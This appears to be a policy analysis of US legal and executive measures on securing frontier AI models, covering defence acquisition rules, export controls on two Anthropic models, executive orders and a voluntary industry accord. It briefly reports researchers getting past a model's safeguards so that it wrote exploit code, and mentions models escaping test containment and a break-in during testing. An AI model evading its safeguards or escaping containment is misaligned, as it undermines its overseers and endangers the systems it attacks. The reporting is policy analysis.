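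### The AI security framework in the 2026 defence act

U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) requires the Pentagon to write a framework of cybersecurity and physical security standards for the AI it acquires, which would cover the model itself. The section is part of the annual defence authorisation act that became law on December 18, 2025.

The definition of what the framework must protect is unusually broad, covering nearly all of a developer's technical assets. It includes the AI system and all components involved in developing and deploying it, such as source code, model weights, details of training methods, training data and the software for testing the model's trustworthiness. If the Pentagon were buying the chatbot in the example, the definition would cover the master copy of the weights, and the training cluster would need protection because it holds the weights and the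 data.

The framework must address these threats:

- insiders, along with other risks to and from the Pentagon's workforce;
- weaknesses in the supply chain, such as counterfeit parts and poisoned data;
- deliberate tampering with AI systems;
- theft or accidental exposure of systems or data.

The framework must also cover staff training, continuous monitoring and incident reporting. Congress did not expressly list the escape of a model from its test environment, but the Pentagon could include it because the framework has to cover "all relevant aspects" of security.

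The section requires more protection where an attacker would gain more. The Pentagon must prioritize the most capable AI systems, and the strictest requirements must offer protection similar to that of national security systems, the government networks used for intelligence, military command and classified information. That is a much higher standard than SP 800-171, which NIST wrote for sensitive but unclassified information.

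Section 1513 directs the Pentagon to amend its purchasing rules, or take similar action, so that companies that develop, deploy, store or host the AI it acquires must follow the framework. A cloud company that only stores a model for the Pentagon would have duties, as would the model's developer. The framework should build on NIST's publications and on CMMC where feasible, which is why Ferraro's *CMMC for AI* compares it with CMMC.

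The requirements could end up weaker because they must be narrowly tailored where practicable, and because the Pentagon must weigh their benefits against how much they would slow AI development. A developer could argue that guarding every copy of a commercial model to military standards would delay its research and make the product too expensive. The Pentagon could answer that a separate, well-guarded copy for the military is of little use if an enemy can steal the same weights from a commercial server. The text allows the Pentagon to accept either argument.

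Congress set no deadline for completing the framework or changing the purchasing rules. It asked only for a progress update within 180 days, by June 16, 2026. U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512*, which covers the Pentagon's own AI security policy, called for a report by August 31. Neither deadline applies to contractors. Developers have nothing to comply with under Section 1513 until the Pentagon puts its requirements into contracts, and the July memo on CMMC still named SP 800-171 as the baseline.

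A House Armed Services subcommittee's proposed text for the 2027 defence act includes a Pentagon programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities, and a framework for deploying new models rapidly.

### Developers without federal contracts

A second developer with an equally capable model might sell only to consumers and ordinary businesses. It would need no FedRAMP authorisation, and neither GSA's clause nor the defence clause would apply to it. The section 1513 framework wouldn't apply either, even if the Pentagon completed it, because it covers only companies that have an agreement with the Pentagon. Yet a spy would gain about as much from stealing this developer's weights as from stealing the federal contractor's.

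A developer can also move from one position to the other. Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026) describes the government's "very public breakup" with Anthropic early in the year, when agencies were ordered to stop using the company's technology. An agency that stops buying from a developer can still enforce surviving contract terms, such as those protecting data the developer has kept, but it can no longer use new purchases to demand better security for the developer's future models.

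## Do export controls require developers to secure their models?

Export controls apply to companies whether or not they sell to the government, so they could cover every American AI developer. They restrict who may receive an item and mostly leave its owner to decide how to protect it. In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued a rule that attached detailed security conditions to model weights, but it abandoned the rule before anyone had to comply. In June 2026 the department used export controls to restrict two Anthropic models. It later lifted those controls, and none of the known terms for doing so mentions protecting Anthropic's weights.

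### From a controlled item to a licence

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the President regulate exports to protect national security and support foreign policy. GAO, Congress's audit office, explains in its legal decision *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) that the President acts mainly through the Commerce Department, whose Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) keeps a list of controlled goods, software and technology and can require a licence to export them.

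An exporter first checks whether its item is on the list, then whether the destination, recipient or intended use triggers a licence requirement. If one does, the exporter must apply to BIS and wait for a decision. The State, Defense and Energy departments normally review the application, and BIS can grant it, grant it with conditions or refuse it. Wilful violators face up to 20 years in prison, and BIS can impose civil penalties without proving intent.

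If a company shows controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States, the law treats this as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. U.S. citizens and permanent residents don't count as foreign persons, but people on temporary work visas do. If an Indian engineer on such a visa opens a controlled design file in San Francisco, for example, the employer may need the same kind of licence as for an export to India.

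This gives companies a strong reason to control access. The developer in the earlier example keeps its weights unencrypted on a server that 2,000 employees can open. Suppose that 600 of them are foreign nationals and that BIS requires a licence to release the weights to any foreign person. The developer must get licences for those 600 or shut them out, but it can still leave the file unencrypted and open to the other 1,400, any of whom might sell a copy. If a hacker in another country steals the file, the hacker has exported it, and the developer has probably broken no export rule.

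One provision gives companies a reason to encrypt their data. Sending unclassified technology abroad, or storing it there, doesn't count as exporting it if the data is encrypted end to end to a federal standard and the company doesn't deliberately store it in Russia or a country under an American arms embargo. The company then doesn't have to apply for an export licence. The provision doesn't require a company that keeps its files in the United States to encrypt them.

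### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Biden administration published its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, on January 15, 2025. It dealt mostly with sales of advanced chips, but it would also have imposed the first export controls on model weights, according to the law firm Steptoe. According to Perkins Coie, another law firm, a developer would have needed a licence to send the weights of a closed model anywhere in the world if training it had taken more than 10^26 computing operations. The rule exempted weights that a developer published on purpose.

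The security conditions were in a supplement to the rule. They applied to "validated end users", companies that BIS would approve in advance to receive advanced chips for data centres abroad, so that they didn't need a licence for each shipment. The supplement, as BIS published it, required these companies to:

- meet the security requirements of FedRAMP High, the programme's strictest level, plus nine further controls from the same NIST catalogue, with a yearly check by an accredited outside assessor;
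- treat advanced weights, and proprietary training techniques, as information that needs the highest protection against theft, tampering and loss;
- store weights on dedicated devices that no other organisation uses;
- limit how fast data can leave through every interface that gives access to the weights, directly or indirectly;
- vet staff who can enter a data centre unescorted, and run a programme to detect insider threats;
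- build server areas without windows, and have guards on patrol or an alarm system with a 15-minute response time.

The limit on data flow is the most inventive of these. A company had to work out how fast each interface needed to send data for its legitimate purpose and block anything faster. If someone could still extract the weights through an interface within six months, the company could offer access only through a narrow, well-defined channel that it had reviewed for resistance to extraction.

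If the weights take up two terabytes, a steady leak of about 127 kilobytes a second would transfer the whole file in six months. An ordinary home connection of 100 megabits a second could do it in under two days. Nearly every useful interface would therefore have needed the stricter treatment.

The supplement's conditions went further than the federal contract rules. They explicitly covered model weights, whereas FedRAMP's scope depends on where federal data is handled. They also covered training techniques, which most security rules don't address, and required companies to follow all the best practices in *Deploying AI Systems Securely*, NSA guidance that is otherwise voluntary.

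Even so, the rule was not a general security standard for developers. A company that kept its models in the United States and didn't want the special status could have ignored the supplement. BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* says that the owner of the chips should apply for that status. A developer that rented its computers would thus have met many of the conditions through its cloud provider, if at all. The main penalty was commercial, since BIS could revoke a company's status or deny it chips and licences.

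Companies had until May 15, 2025, to comply with most of the rule, and until January 15, 2026, to meet the data centre, cybersecurity and staff vetting conditions. On May 13, 2025, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and told officials not to enforce it. BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) gave two main reasons: the requirements would have burdened companies and stifled innovation, and the rule would have offended dozens of countries by treating them as second-tier partners. Neither reason was an objection to securing model weights, but the decision covered the security conditions along with the rest of the rule.

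The rule remained on the books for more than a year afterwards. GAO found in May 2026 that it was still legally in effect, though nobody enforced it. Gayed's *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)* (2026) reported in December that BIS had formally repealed it. BIS's new chip rule took effect on November 19. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), it restricts data centres that sell significant computing power to companies with headquarters in China and other embargoed countries. That limits who can use American chips remotely, which is separate from how a developer protects its models.

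### The June 2026 controls on Mythos and Fable

BIS can also impose a licence requirement on a single company by sending it an is-informed letter, which specifies the item, recipient or use that needs a licence. The requirement can apply even if the item isn't on any list. The government doesn't publish these letters, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes that Commerce has used them fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to specific Chinese buyers.

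On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released two versions of one model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against misuse. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few partners for defensive cybersecurity work. Three days later, the company received an is-informed letter signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick.

Bloomberg obtained a copy of the letter and quoted it in a story published by News Times as *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Lutnick ordered Anthropic to apply for a licence before exporting the two models to "any destination worldwide" or to any foreign person, including those inside the United States. He threatened criminal and civil penalties and set no end date for the order.

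Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. Its own foreign staff also lost access. Anthropic's other models stayed online. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes Fable 5 as a commercial model used by hundreds of millions of people.

#### The legal basis

The letter relied on two powers, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One is a section of the 2018 Act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach a foreign military intelligence service.

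Mayer Brown thought two steps in the letter were new. Commerce treated the model itself as a controlled item, whereas the Diffusion Rule had controlled only weights, and it treated remote use of a model as an export. A Fable 5 user never receives the weights, and BIS had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. The Remote Access Security Act, a bill before Congress, would give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that its sponsors thought BIS lacked that power. Mayer Brown also found no precedent for a worldwide ban based on a regulation about military intelligence in particular countries.

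The Next Web (2026) reported that Legion LegalTech, an American customer of Anthropic, sued in federal court in Washington on June 23 to vacate the order. The company argued, among other things, that Commerce had exceeded its powers under the Act.

#### The reason

The known text of the letter gives a legal ground but little evidence. Reuters, which also saw a copy, reported in the Miami Herald that Lutnick cited a risk of use by military intelligence in China, Russia or other countries of concern. Bloomberg reported that he gave no basis for the restrictions beyond the laws he cited. Both accounts can be right, because the regulation names that risk, and Lutnick could have repeated its wording without explaining why it applied to these models.

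Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives the fullest account of what prompted the letter. Researchers at Amazon had found prompts that got past Fable 5's safeguards, and the model then identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic tested weaker models and found they could do the same. This account comes from the company under restriction, though Anthropic also reported that government testers at CAISI agreed the safeguards were extraordinarily strong.

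Other details come from unnamed sources. Press reports said Amazon's chief executive had alerted the White House. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported the administration's view that Anthropic had failed to respond seriously to the warning. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, wouldn't confirm the story about Amazon's chief executive when a House committee questioned him in July. He testified that the decision rested on the government's "evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model", according to S&P Global (2026).

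According to all of these accounts, the concern was what users could get the model to do. Nobody is known to have alleged that Anthropic guarded its weights or computers poorly. The closest thing to a security complaint was about Anthropic's choice of partners. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported American concern that a partner with access to Mythos, said to be a South Korean telecoms company, was too close to China.

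#### How access returned

On June 26 Lutnick allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, and let Anthropic's own foreign employees use it again. Semafor counted more than 100 organisations on the list. Lutnick wrote that "appropriate safeguards" were in place, but the passages reporters quoted don't describe them. Fable 5 remained under export controls until June 30, when a third letter lifted the requirement for both models. Anthropic restored public access to Fable 5 the next day.

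Reuters saw the June 30 letter, and *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) lists the three commitments on which Lutnick based his decision. Anthropic published a longer list, which mixes existing work with new proposals.

| Commitment | Source | Does it concern Anthropic's own security? |
|---|---|---|
| Detect and address security risks proactively | June 30 letter, in Sobhan | Possibly, since the words could cover stolen weights, but no published detail supports that reading |
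| Work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models | June 30 letter, in Sobhan | Unclear; the known discussion is about releases |
| Report malicious activity to the government | June 30 letter, in Sobhan | Perhaps, if it includes attempts to steal the models |
| Block the technique that Amazon found | Anthropic | No; a new filter stops it in over 99% of cases |
| Let the government test models and safeguards before release | Anthropic | No |
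| Share findings about misuse and ways around safeguards | Anthropic | No |
| Provide staff and computing power for joint research | Anthropic | Not directly |
| Work towards a shared, voluntary security and evaluation standard | Anthropic | It might in future, but it sets no requirement now |

Nothing in the table resembles the Diffusion Rule's dedicated devices or staff vetting. Commerce may have asked for such measures privately, but if it did, other developers have no way of learning what they were.

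### A lever without a standard

With its June letters, Commerce took two leading products off the market in an evening, without a new law or a public hearing. Kessler told Congress that the department didn't need the interagency review that licence applications go through. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls if Anthropic breaks its commitments. A company that could lose its main product overnight has good reason to agree to better security if officials ask for it.

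Kessler told the committee that BIS can restrict the spread of a developer's models if the company ignores the voluntary framework in the President's June executive order, and that the industry now knows this, S&P Global reported. On the day Commerce eased the Mythos controls, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to selected partners, at the government's request. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, treats the two events as connected.

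BIS could use the same power to require security measures. It often attaches conditions to licences, so it could allow a developer's foreign staff and customers to use a model only if the developer stores the weights on dedicated devices and passes an outside assessment. BIS could take most of the wording from the Diffusion Rule's supplement.

But a letter to one company doesn't tell any other company what to do. Four members of the House, two from each party, made this point in a June 18 letter to Lutnick. In twelve questions published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026), they asked what criteria Commerce had applied, whether it had tested other developers' models against them, what Anthropic would have to do to get the order lifted, and whether Commerce had followed the consultation and public notice process that the 2018 Act prescribes for controls on emerging technologies. Other developers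 would have needed the same answers to avoid a similar order.

Secrecy also makes it hard to tell a security decision from a political one. The Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in February, and Just Security noted speculation that the government was singling the company out. Published criteria would let outsiders check whether a decision was based on security. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants it to do so under a statute, through a transparent process based on technical facts. Kessler responded to calls for more rulemaking by saying he didn't think more regulation "equates to more national security".

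Export controls also work badly for the models that most need protection. They depend on an export, so they give the government little power over a model that a developer keeps in the United States and shares only with American staff. Such an unreleased model may be more capable than anything on sale, and so a better target for a foreign intelligence service. Commerce's claim that remote use is an export would not help, because the model has no foreign users.

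Mayer Brown suggests a more regular procedure. BIS has a holding category for items it wants to control before it settles on a permanent entry in its list, and it could use that category to publish the technical features that make a model a concern. Every developer would then know which of its models need a licence. BIS would still have to write security conditions, like those it dropped in 2025, to tell developers how to guard the weights.

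## What do the executive orders say about developers' own security?

President Biden's 2023 executive order is the only one that has required AI developers in general to do anything about the security of their own models. It made them report how they protected their model weights. President Trump revoked it on his first day back in office. His own main order on AI and cybersecurity, Executive Order 14409 of June 2, 2026, assigns many tasks to federal agencies but imposes no duties on developers.

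### From Order 14110 to the AI Action Plan

Executive Order 14110 of October 30, 2023, directed the Commerce Department to require regular reports from companies that were training very large models or planned to. The initial threshold was 10^26 computing operations, which the AI Diffusion Rule later used too. Companies had to describe the physical and digital measures that protected their training runs and model weights, state who owned and held the weights, and share their safety test results.

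The reporting duty was binding because Biden imposed it under the Defense Production Act. The Act lets the government demand information about industries that matter to national defence, and a company that wilfully refuses risks criminal penalties. Critics objected that Congress had meant this power for occasional surveys of defence suppliers, not for regular supervision of a civilian technology.

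The order required only disclosure, and the reports went to the government, not to the public. The developer in the earlier example, with its open server and 2,000 employees, would have complied by reporting that arrangement accurately. Officials would have learned of the weakness, perhaps before a theft, but the order gave them no power to make the company fix it.

In September 2024 BIS proposed a regulation to make the reports quarterly. Developers above the threshold would have notified BIS of their plans for the next six months and then answered its detailed questions within 30 days. BIS had not finished the regulation when Trump took office on January 20, 2025. That day he used Order 14148 to revoke Order 14110 (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Some guidance NIST wrote under Biden's order is still available, including a 2024 guide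 to secure development practices for AI models, but it is voluntary.

Biden issued two more relevant orders in his last week in office. Order 14141 directed the Defense and Energy departments to lease federal land for large AI data centres and to include security terms in the leases. Those terms would not have applied to a developer that built on private land. Trump revoked this order in July 2025.

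The other, Order 14144, dealt with federal cybersecurity in general. It contained the plan for CISA to check software suppliers' attestations, and its section on AI mostly promoted the use of AI to defend networks. Trump kept the order but cut it back in June 2025 with Order 14306, which removed the attestation plan. The surviving text on AI gives tasks to agencies, not developers. It directs agencies to open their cyber defence data to researchers and to track flaws in AI software as they do those in other software.

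Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 is a policy document with no legal force of its own. It recommended that defence, homeland security and intelligence agencies work with leading developers to protect their innovations from hackers and disloyal insiders. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of NIST that tests advanced models, was to help. The plan identified the right threats, but each developer could decide whether to cooperate. It also called for new technical standards for high-security data centres, but only for those that serve the military and intelligence agencies.

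### Order 14409, clause by clause

Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, opens with a policy statement that includes the aim of protecting American "ingenuity and intellectual property from exploitation and theft by adversaries". Model weights are among the most valuable intellectual property an adversary could steal, but none of the order's later clauses directs developers to protect them.

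| Clause | Who must act | Task and deadline | What it requires of a developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2(a), 2(b) | The Committee on National Security Systems; the Pentagon | Prioritise the defence of national security and military systems by July 2 | Nothing |
| 2(c) | CISA | Issue directives to civilian agencies, and help states and critical infrastructure get defensive tools, by July 2 | Nothing |
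| 2(d) | Treasury, with the NSA and CISA | Form a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities by July 2 | Nothing, though AI companies may take part |
| 2(e), 2(f) | The White House budget office; the federal personnel office | Look for grant money for AI that finds vulnerabilities by July 2; expand cybersecurity hiring by August 1 | Nothing |
| 3(a) | Treasury, the NSA and CISA | Create a classified test of models' cyber capability by August 1 | Nothing |
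| 3(b) | Treasury, the NSA and CISA | Design a voluntary framework for early access to models by August 1 | Nothing, unless it joins |
| 3(c) | Nobody | Disclaims mandatory licensing | Nothing |
| 4 | The Attorney General | Give priority to prosecuting people who use AI for hacking; no deadline | Nothing beyond existing criminal law |

The directives in section 2(c), officially called "Binding Operational Directives", bind civilian federal agencies. They can also affect a company that runs a system on an agency's behalf, but only for that system, so they don't cover a developer's research network.

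The clearinghouse in section 2(d) deals with vulnerabilities in software generally. Its members coordinate the search for vulnerabilities, verify them and help distribute patches. An AI developer could contribute a model that is good at finding vulnerabilities, and might receive warnings about software it uses. That would make the developer somewhat safer, but the order doesn't require it to install any patches. The Congressional Research Service also noted that the order relied on existing funds and that the Treasury had not specifically requested money for the clearinghouse in its 2027 budget.

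Section 3(a) creates a category called "covered frontier model". Agencies build a classified set of tests that measure how well models can carry out cyber operations, and choose the score at which a model counts as covered. The director of the NSA then decides which models qualify. The government shares its assessments with developers "as appropriate", so a company may not know the threshold in advance.

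This test measures what a model can do to other people's computers, not how easily someone could steal the model. Two developers with equally capable models would get the same result even if one had excellent defences and the other had almost none. A model that was poor at hacking but could help design a biological weapon might fall below the threshold, although its theft could be just as dangerous.

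Under section 3(b), agencies design a framework that gives developers three options. A developer can ask the government whether a model under development is covered. It can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". It can also work with the government to choose those partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure who would use the model to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems. Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026) reported that an earlier draft had allowed up to 90 days for the review.

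The government already had arrangements of this kind. On May 5, four weeks before the order, CAISI announced voluntary agreements with several leading developers that gave it access to their models before release, according to the accounting and consulting firm EY. Order 14409 moved the review closer to the security agencies, since the Treasury, the NSA and CISA lead the work and NIST has only a consulting role, through the Commerce Secretary.

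Section 3(c) states that nothing in section 3 authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing models, so the framework can't be read as a licence. The provision doesn't apply to a security standard, such as a rule that developers must encrypt their weights, because a company could follow that rule without asking anyone's permission to release a model.

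Section 4 targets criminals who use AI. In principle it could also apply to a developer that deliberately sent its agents into someone else's network, but it changes nothing for a developer that carelessly lets a model escape.

### The cybersecurity phrase in section 3(b)(ii)

Only one phrase in the order comes close to a security requirement for advanced models. Developers may give the government access to a covered model "subject to appropriate confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider-risk" and intellectual property protections, along with limits on use and disclosure. The phrase contains the word "requirements", but it doesn't specify what practices or level of protection are required, or who must comply.

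The most natural reading is that these terms bind the government. They set conditions on the access officials receive, and most of them are what a company normally demands before it shows a trade secret to an outsider, who must agree not to disclose it, use it for anything else, or let it leak. On this reading, "insider-risk" refers to federal employees and contractors who could copy or misuse the model. That concern is reasonable, since the Congressional Research Service warns that concentrating sensitive details about models in federal systems could attract attackers.

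One could also read the phrase as binding the developer, though the sentence would be an odd way to impose such a duty. The government might not want to receive a model it considers dangerous from a company that leaves another copy unprotected, and "cybersecurity" is broad enough to cover both parties' security. But the sentence describes an option for developers, and the protections are conditions on that option. If the drafters had wanted to regulate how developers store their weights, they could have said so in a few words, as BIS did in the Diffusion Rule.

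The agencies could still sign an agreement with each company that places duties on both sides. A developer might promise, for example, to limit the number of employees who can copy a covered model while the NSA is testing it. That promise could be binding as a contract, but it would apply only to companies that chose to sign, and perhaps only during the 30-day review.

If the developer with the open server joins the framework, the NSA might test the model in a secure facility, vet everyone involved and delete its own copy afterwards. The government would then have met every condition in the phrase, on the most natural reading, but any of the developer's 2,000 employees could still sell the weights. The order also doesn't specify whether "access" means a copy of the weights or a connection to the developer's own servers. If it means a connection, the government's precautions protect its test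 results, while the model stays on the developer's servers.

The phrase also doesn't cover the trusted partners who get the model next. Section 3(b)(iii) lets the government help choose them, and officials could presumably reject a partner with weak security or ties to China, but the order sets no security conditions for partners either.

### The framework nobody has published

The agencies finished the framework on time. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reported on August 3 that a White House official had confirmed this without giving details of the contents. It also reported that the White House would discuss the framework with companies the next day. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) added that the White House would not say who had seen the document or when companies would start using it.

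The framework was still unpublished on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. It was also unpublished on October 13, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, listed what outsiders did not know, including which models the framework covers, who has access to it, and whether a participating company may still share its models with foreign governments. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank where Adam Conner directs technology policy, called the framework the final action that Order 14409 required. This suggests that agencies had completed their other tasks by then, though it doesn't show how well they did them.

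The secrecy puts smaller companies at a disadvantage. Stan (2026) reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that large developers had read the document, while open-source developers were largely left out of the preview. A coalition of groups from the left and the right wants the White House to publish it, and several senators have written to the administration asking for information.

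There are reasons to keep the framework's tests secret. If the NSA published them, a developer could train a model to score just below the threshold, and a hostile government could learn which abilities worry American officials most. These reasons apply much less to security practices for developers, since a thief gains little from knowing that two employees must approve every transfer of the weights. NIST publishes its catalogues of controls for government systems without any obvious harm.

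The framework may contain detailed security terms for developers. If it does, a company that has not seen them cannot follow them, and Congress and the public cannot judge whether they are adequate.

### Memorandum 11

Three days after Order 14409, Trump signed a national security presidential memorandum, which instructs agencies much as an executive order does. It deals more directly with the security of AI companies than the order does. Section 4(c) of the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) told the Pentagon, the Energy Department, the Director of National Intelligence and the NSA to form partnerships with companies within 120 days, by October 3, to help secure the country's most advanced AI.

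The help on offer could be substantial:

- intelligence about threats;
- joint exercises in which a friendly team attacks the company's AI systems;
- assistance with vetting staff;
- research on defences that companies cannot develop alone;
- better physical and digital security for data centres;
- technical support like that given to defence suppliers.

The memorandum also mentions "malicious distillation attacks", in which a competitor collects large numbers of a model's answers and uses them to train an imitation. Even perfect protection of the weights would not stop these attacks, because the competitor doesn't need to break into the developer's systems.

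These partnerships could make up for developers' lack of classified intelligence. The vetting would also help, since few developers can investigate a job applicant's links to a foreign intelligence service as thoroughly as the government can. But section 4(c) covers only "willing" companies, so a developer can decline the help without incurring any obligation. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* also describes the effort as voluntary.

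Section 5(e) of the memorandum gives defence and intelligence leaders 120 days to prepare "baseline AI security practices" for the "national security enterprise". The memorandum defines that enterprise as the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and other agencies with a national security role, which does not include developers.

The practices could still apply to AI developers through contracts. The memorandum defines AI security as protection for everything from chips and data to finished applications, at every stage from design through deployment. If the Pentagon wrote practices that broad into its contracts, as Congress wants under section 1513 of the 2026 defence act, a supplier might have to protect its training cluster.

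The strictest terms for suppliers concern the government's control of what it buys. Under section 2(c), agencies must use contracts or other means to prevent any company from switching off, degrading or materially changing an AI system that the military depends on without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, though they can grant waivers of up to a year.

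To comply with the memorandum, a developer would have to control every update to the military's copy of a model and record who made each one. Those controls would make secret tampering harder, but they would not protect the master copy from theft. They seem mainly meant to stop the supplier itself from interfering. The government was in a dispute with Anthropic over military uses of Claude when Trump signed the memorandum.

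### The September accord

The White House responded to the summer's escapes with another voluntary arrangement, the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed on September 29. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reported that the accord calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and oversight by independent board members. The accord is not legally binding, though Trump called it "morally binding".

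The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reported that the accord's subjects include protections against unintended system access, and that Trump planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety. These protections are presumably a promise about containment, so the accord goes further into developers' own security than Order 14409 does. An outside audit could also find problems that a company has missed or chosen not to disclose, though its value depends largely on what the auditors check. Without an agreed standard, auditors can describe a company's practices and give an opinion of them, but cannot find the company in breach.

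The accord could have some legal effect through the FTC's power over deceptive claims. A company that advertised its compliance to customers but had no outside audits might be liable. For most of the accord's terms, though, a deception case would fail because the promises are too general to be clearly false.

Basu noted that the text refers to future "laws or regulations", which leaves a stricter system possible. The signatories and officials disagreed about how much more was needed. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the accord only "a start", while David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, presented it as companies accepting responsibility for safety. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the Vice President used the occasion to praise the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating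 them.

Trump also signed an executive order that day. It replaces the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official use (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026) and adds no security duties.

### Is the voluntary framework really a licence?

Some critics think the voluntary framework has become compulsory in practice. The Center for American Progress calls it a "de facto licensing" system. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank on the right, reached much the same conclusion by June 26. It says events have confirmed its author's view, held since the signing, that the order created an involuntary system of approval before release.

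The main evidence is the release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6. OpenAI had planned to open the model to everyone on June 26. At the government's request, it instead gave access to a small group of partners and told officials who they were. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" when he announced it. On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch, and the Center for American Progress quotes that report as proof that government approval had become a normal step.

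OpenAI could have refused the request. But two weeks earlier, Commerce had used export controls to force Anthropic's newest models offline, so OpenAI had good reason to consider the consequences of refusing. *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026), by the risk intelligence company RANE, describes the limited launch as the result of pressure. OpenAI objected at the time that this kind of process should not become the "long-term default". Hale's *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* (2026) reported that the White House was also urging Meta that week to submit its models for review.

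The administration maintains that the framework is voluntary. The White House's *Fact Sheet* on Order 14409 says that the order authorises no mandatory licensing, contrasts it with Biden's "top-down regulatory approach" and denies that the government picks winners and losers. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) also reported on the day of signing that the order didn't compel companies to share information about their models. Just Security notes that the order invokes no statute that would permit compulsory licensing, and that a court would quickly stop an attempt to impose it without one.

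The White House describes the order's text correctly, but critics are mostly right that companies are under pressure to follow the framework. Section 3(c) limits only what section 3 authorises, and section 5 doesn't change agencies' existing legal powers. Commerce could therefore restrict Anthropic's models ten days after the signing without violating the order. The critics' strongest evidence is Kessler's warning to Congress about companies that ignore the framework, because a company that heard it would hardly feel free to decline.

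The GPT-5.6 release is weaker evidence about the framework. OpenAI agreed to the limited launch about five weeks before the agencies finished the document, so it was responding to a request from officials rather than following the framework's terms. The restriction lasted 12 days. One release can't show whether officials treat every advanced model the same way, and the secrecy around the framework makes that hard to find out.

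The Center for American Progress accepts that the restrictions on Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. But it objects that officials act without published criteria, explicit authority from Congress or a clear way to challenge their decisions in court, so a President could use the system to reward friends and punish opponents. RANE worries that delays will slow American companies and help their Chinese rivals.

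### Control over release and security at the developer

Even if the critics are right that no American company can release an advanced model without the government's approval, developers would still have no security standard to meet. An approval system controls when a model becomes available and to whom, while a security standard would control who can copy the weights, what the company's agents can access and how quickly anyone would notice an intruder.

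Thieves can steal a model's weights before its release. The weights exist from the start of training, and a developer may use a finished model internally for months before offering it to anyone else. If officials delay a release, the newest and most capable model stays inside the company longer. The public could not use GPT-5.6 during the 12 days it was restricted, but nothing in the known terms of the restriction made the model harder to steal.

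A release decision also comes too late to prevent containment failures during testing. The Hugging Face break-in happened during the kind of test a developer needs to run before anyone can decide whether a model is safe to release. A government review might lead to more of these tests. The useful precautions are isolated networks and reliable monitoring, which a developer needs in place before the test starts.

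Conversely, a company could guard its weights well enough to stop a foreign intelligence service and then sell access to a model that helps any customer write malware. A security standard would not prohibit that sale, though the government might have good reason to delay it. The problem the Amazon researchers found with Fable 5 was of this kind.

Officials could combine the two by refusing early access or approval to any developer that doesn't protect its model weights in specified ways. They would still have to choose the required protections and announce them early enough for developers to prepare, since rebuilding a data centre or vetting staff may take a year or more, much longer than changing a launch date.

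## Why do the orders name no specific security practices?

Officials have not publicly explained why the executive orders set out no security practices for AI developers. The two reasons best supported by the evidence are that the Trump administration prefers not to regulate AI companies and that it wrote Order 14409 mainly to protect other people's software. The President's limited legal authority explains why the order imposes no duties, but he could still have recommended specific practices. The lack of staff and settled standards probably mattered less. The secret framework may contain detailed requirements, but that is conjecture.

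### Legal authority

No statute gives the President general power to set security rules for AI companies. The version of Order 14409 published by the White House cites only "the Constitution and the laws of the United States" as its authority. The Institute for Law & AI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* concludes that a robust system for tracking and licensing frontier models would almost certainly need new legislation, though parts of it might be possible under existing laws.

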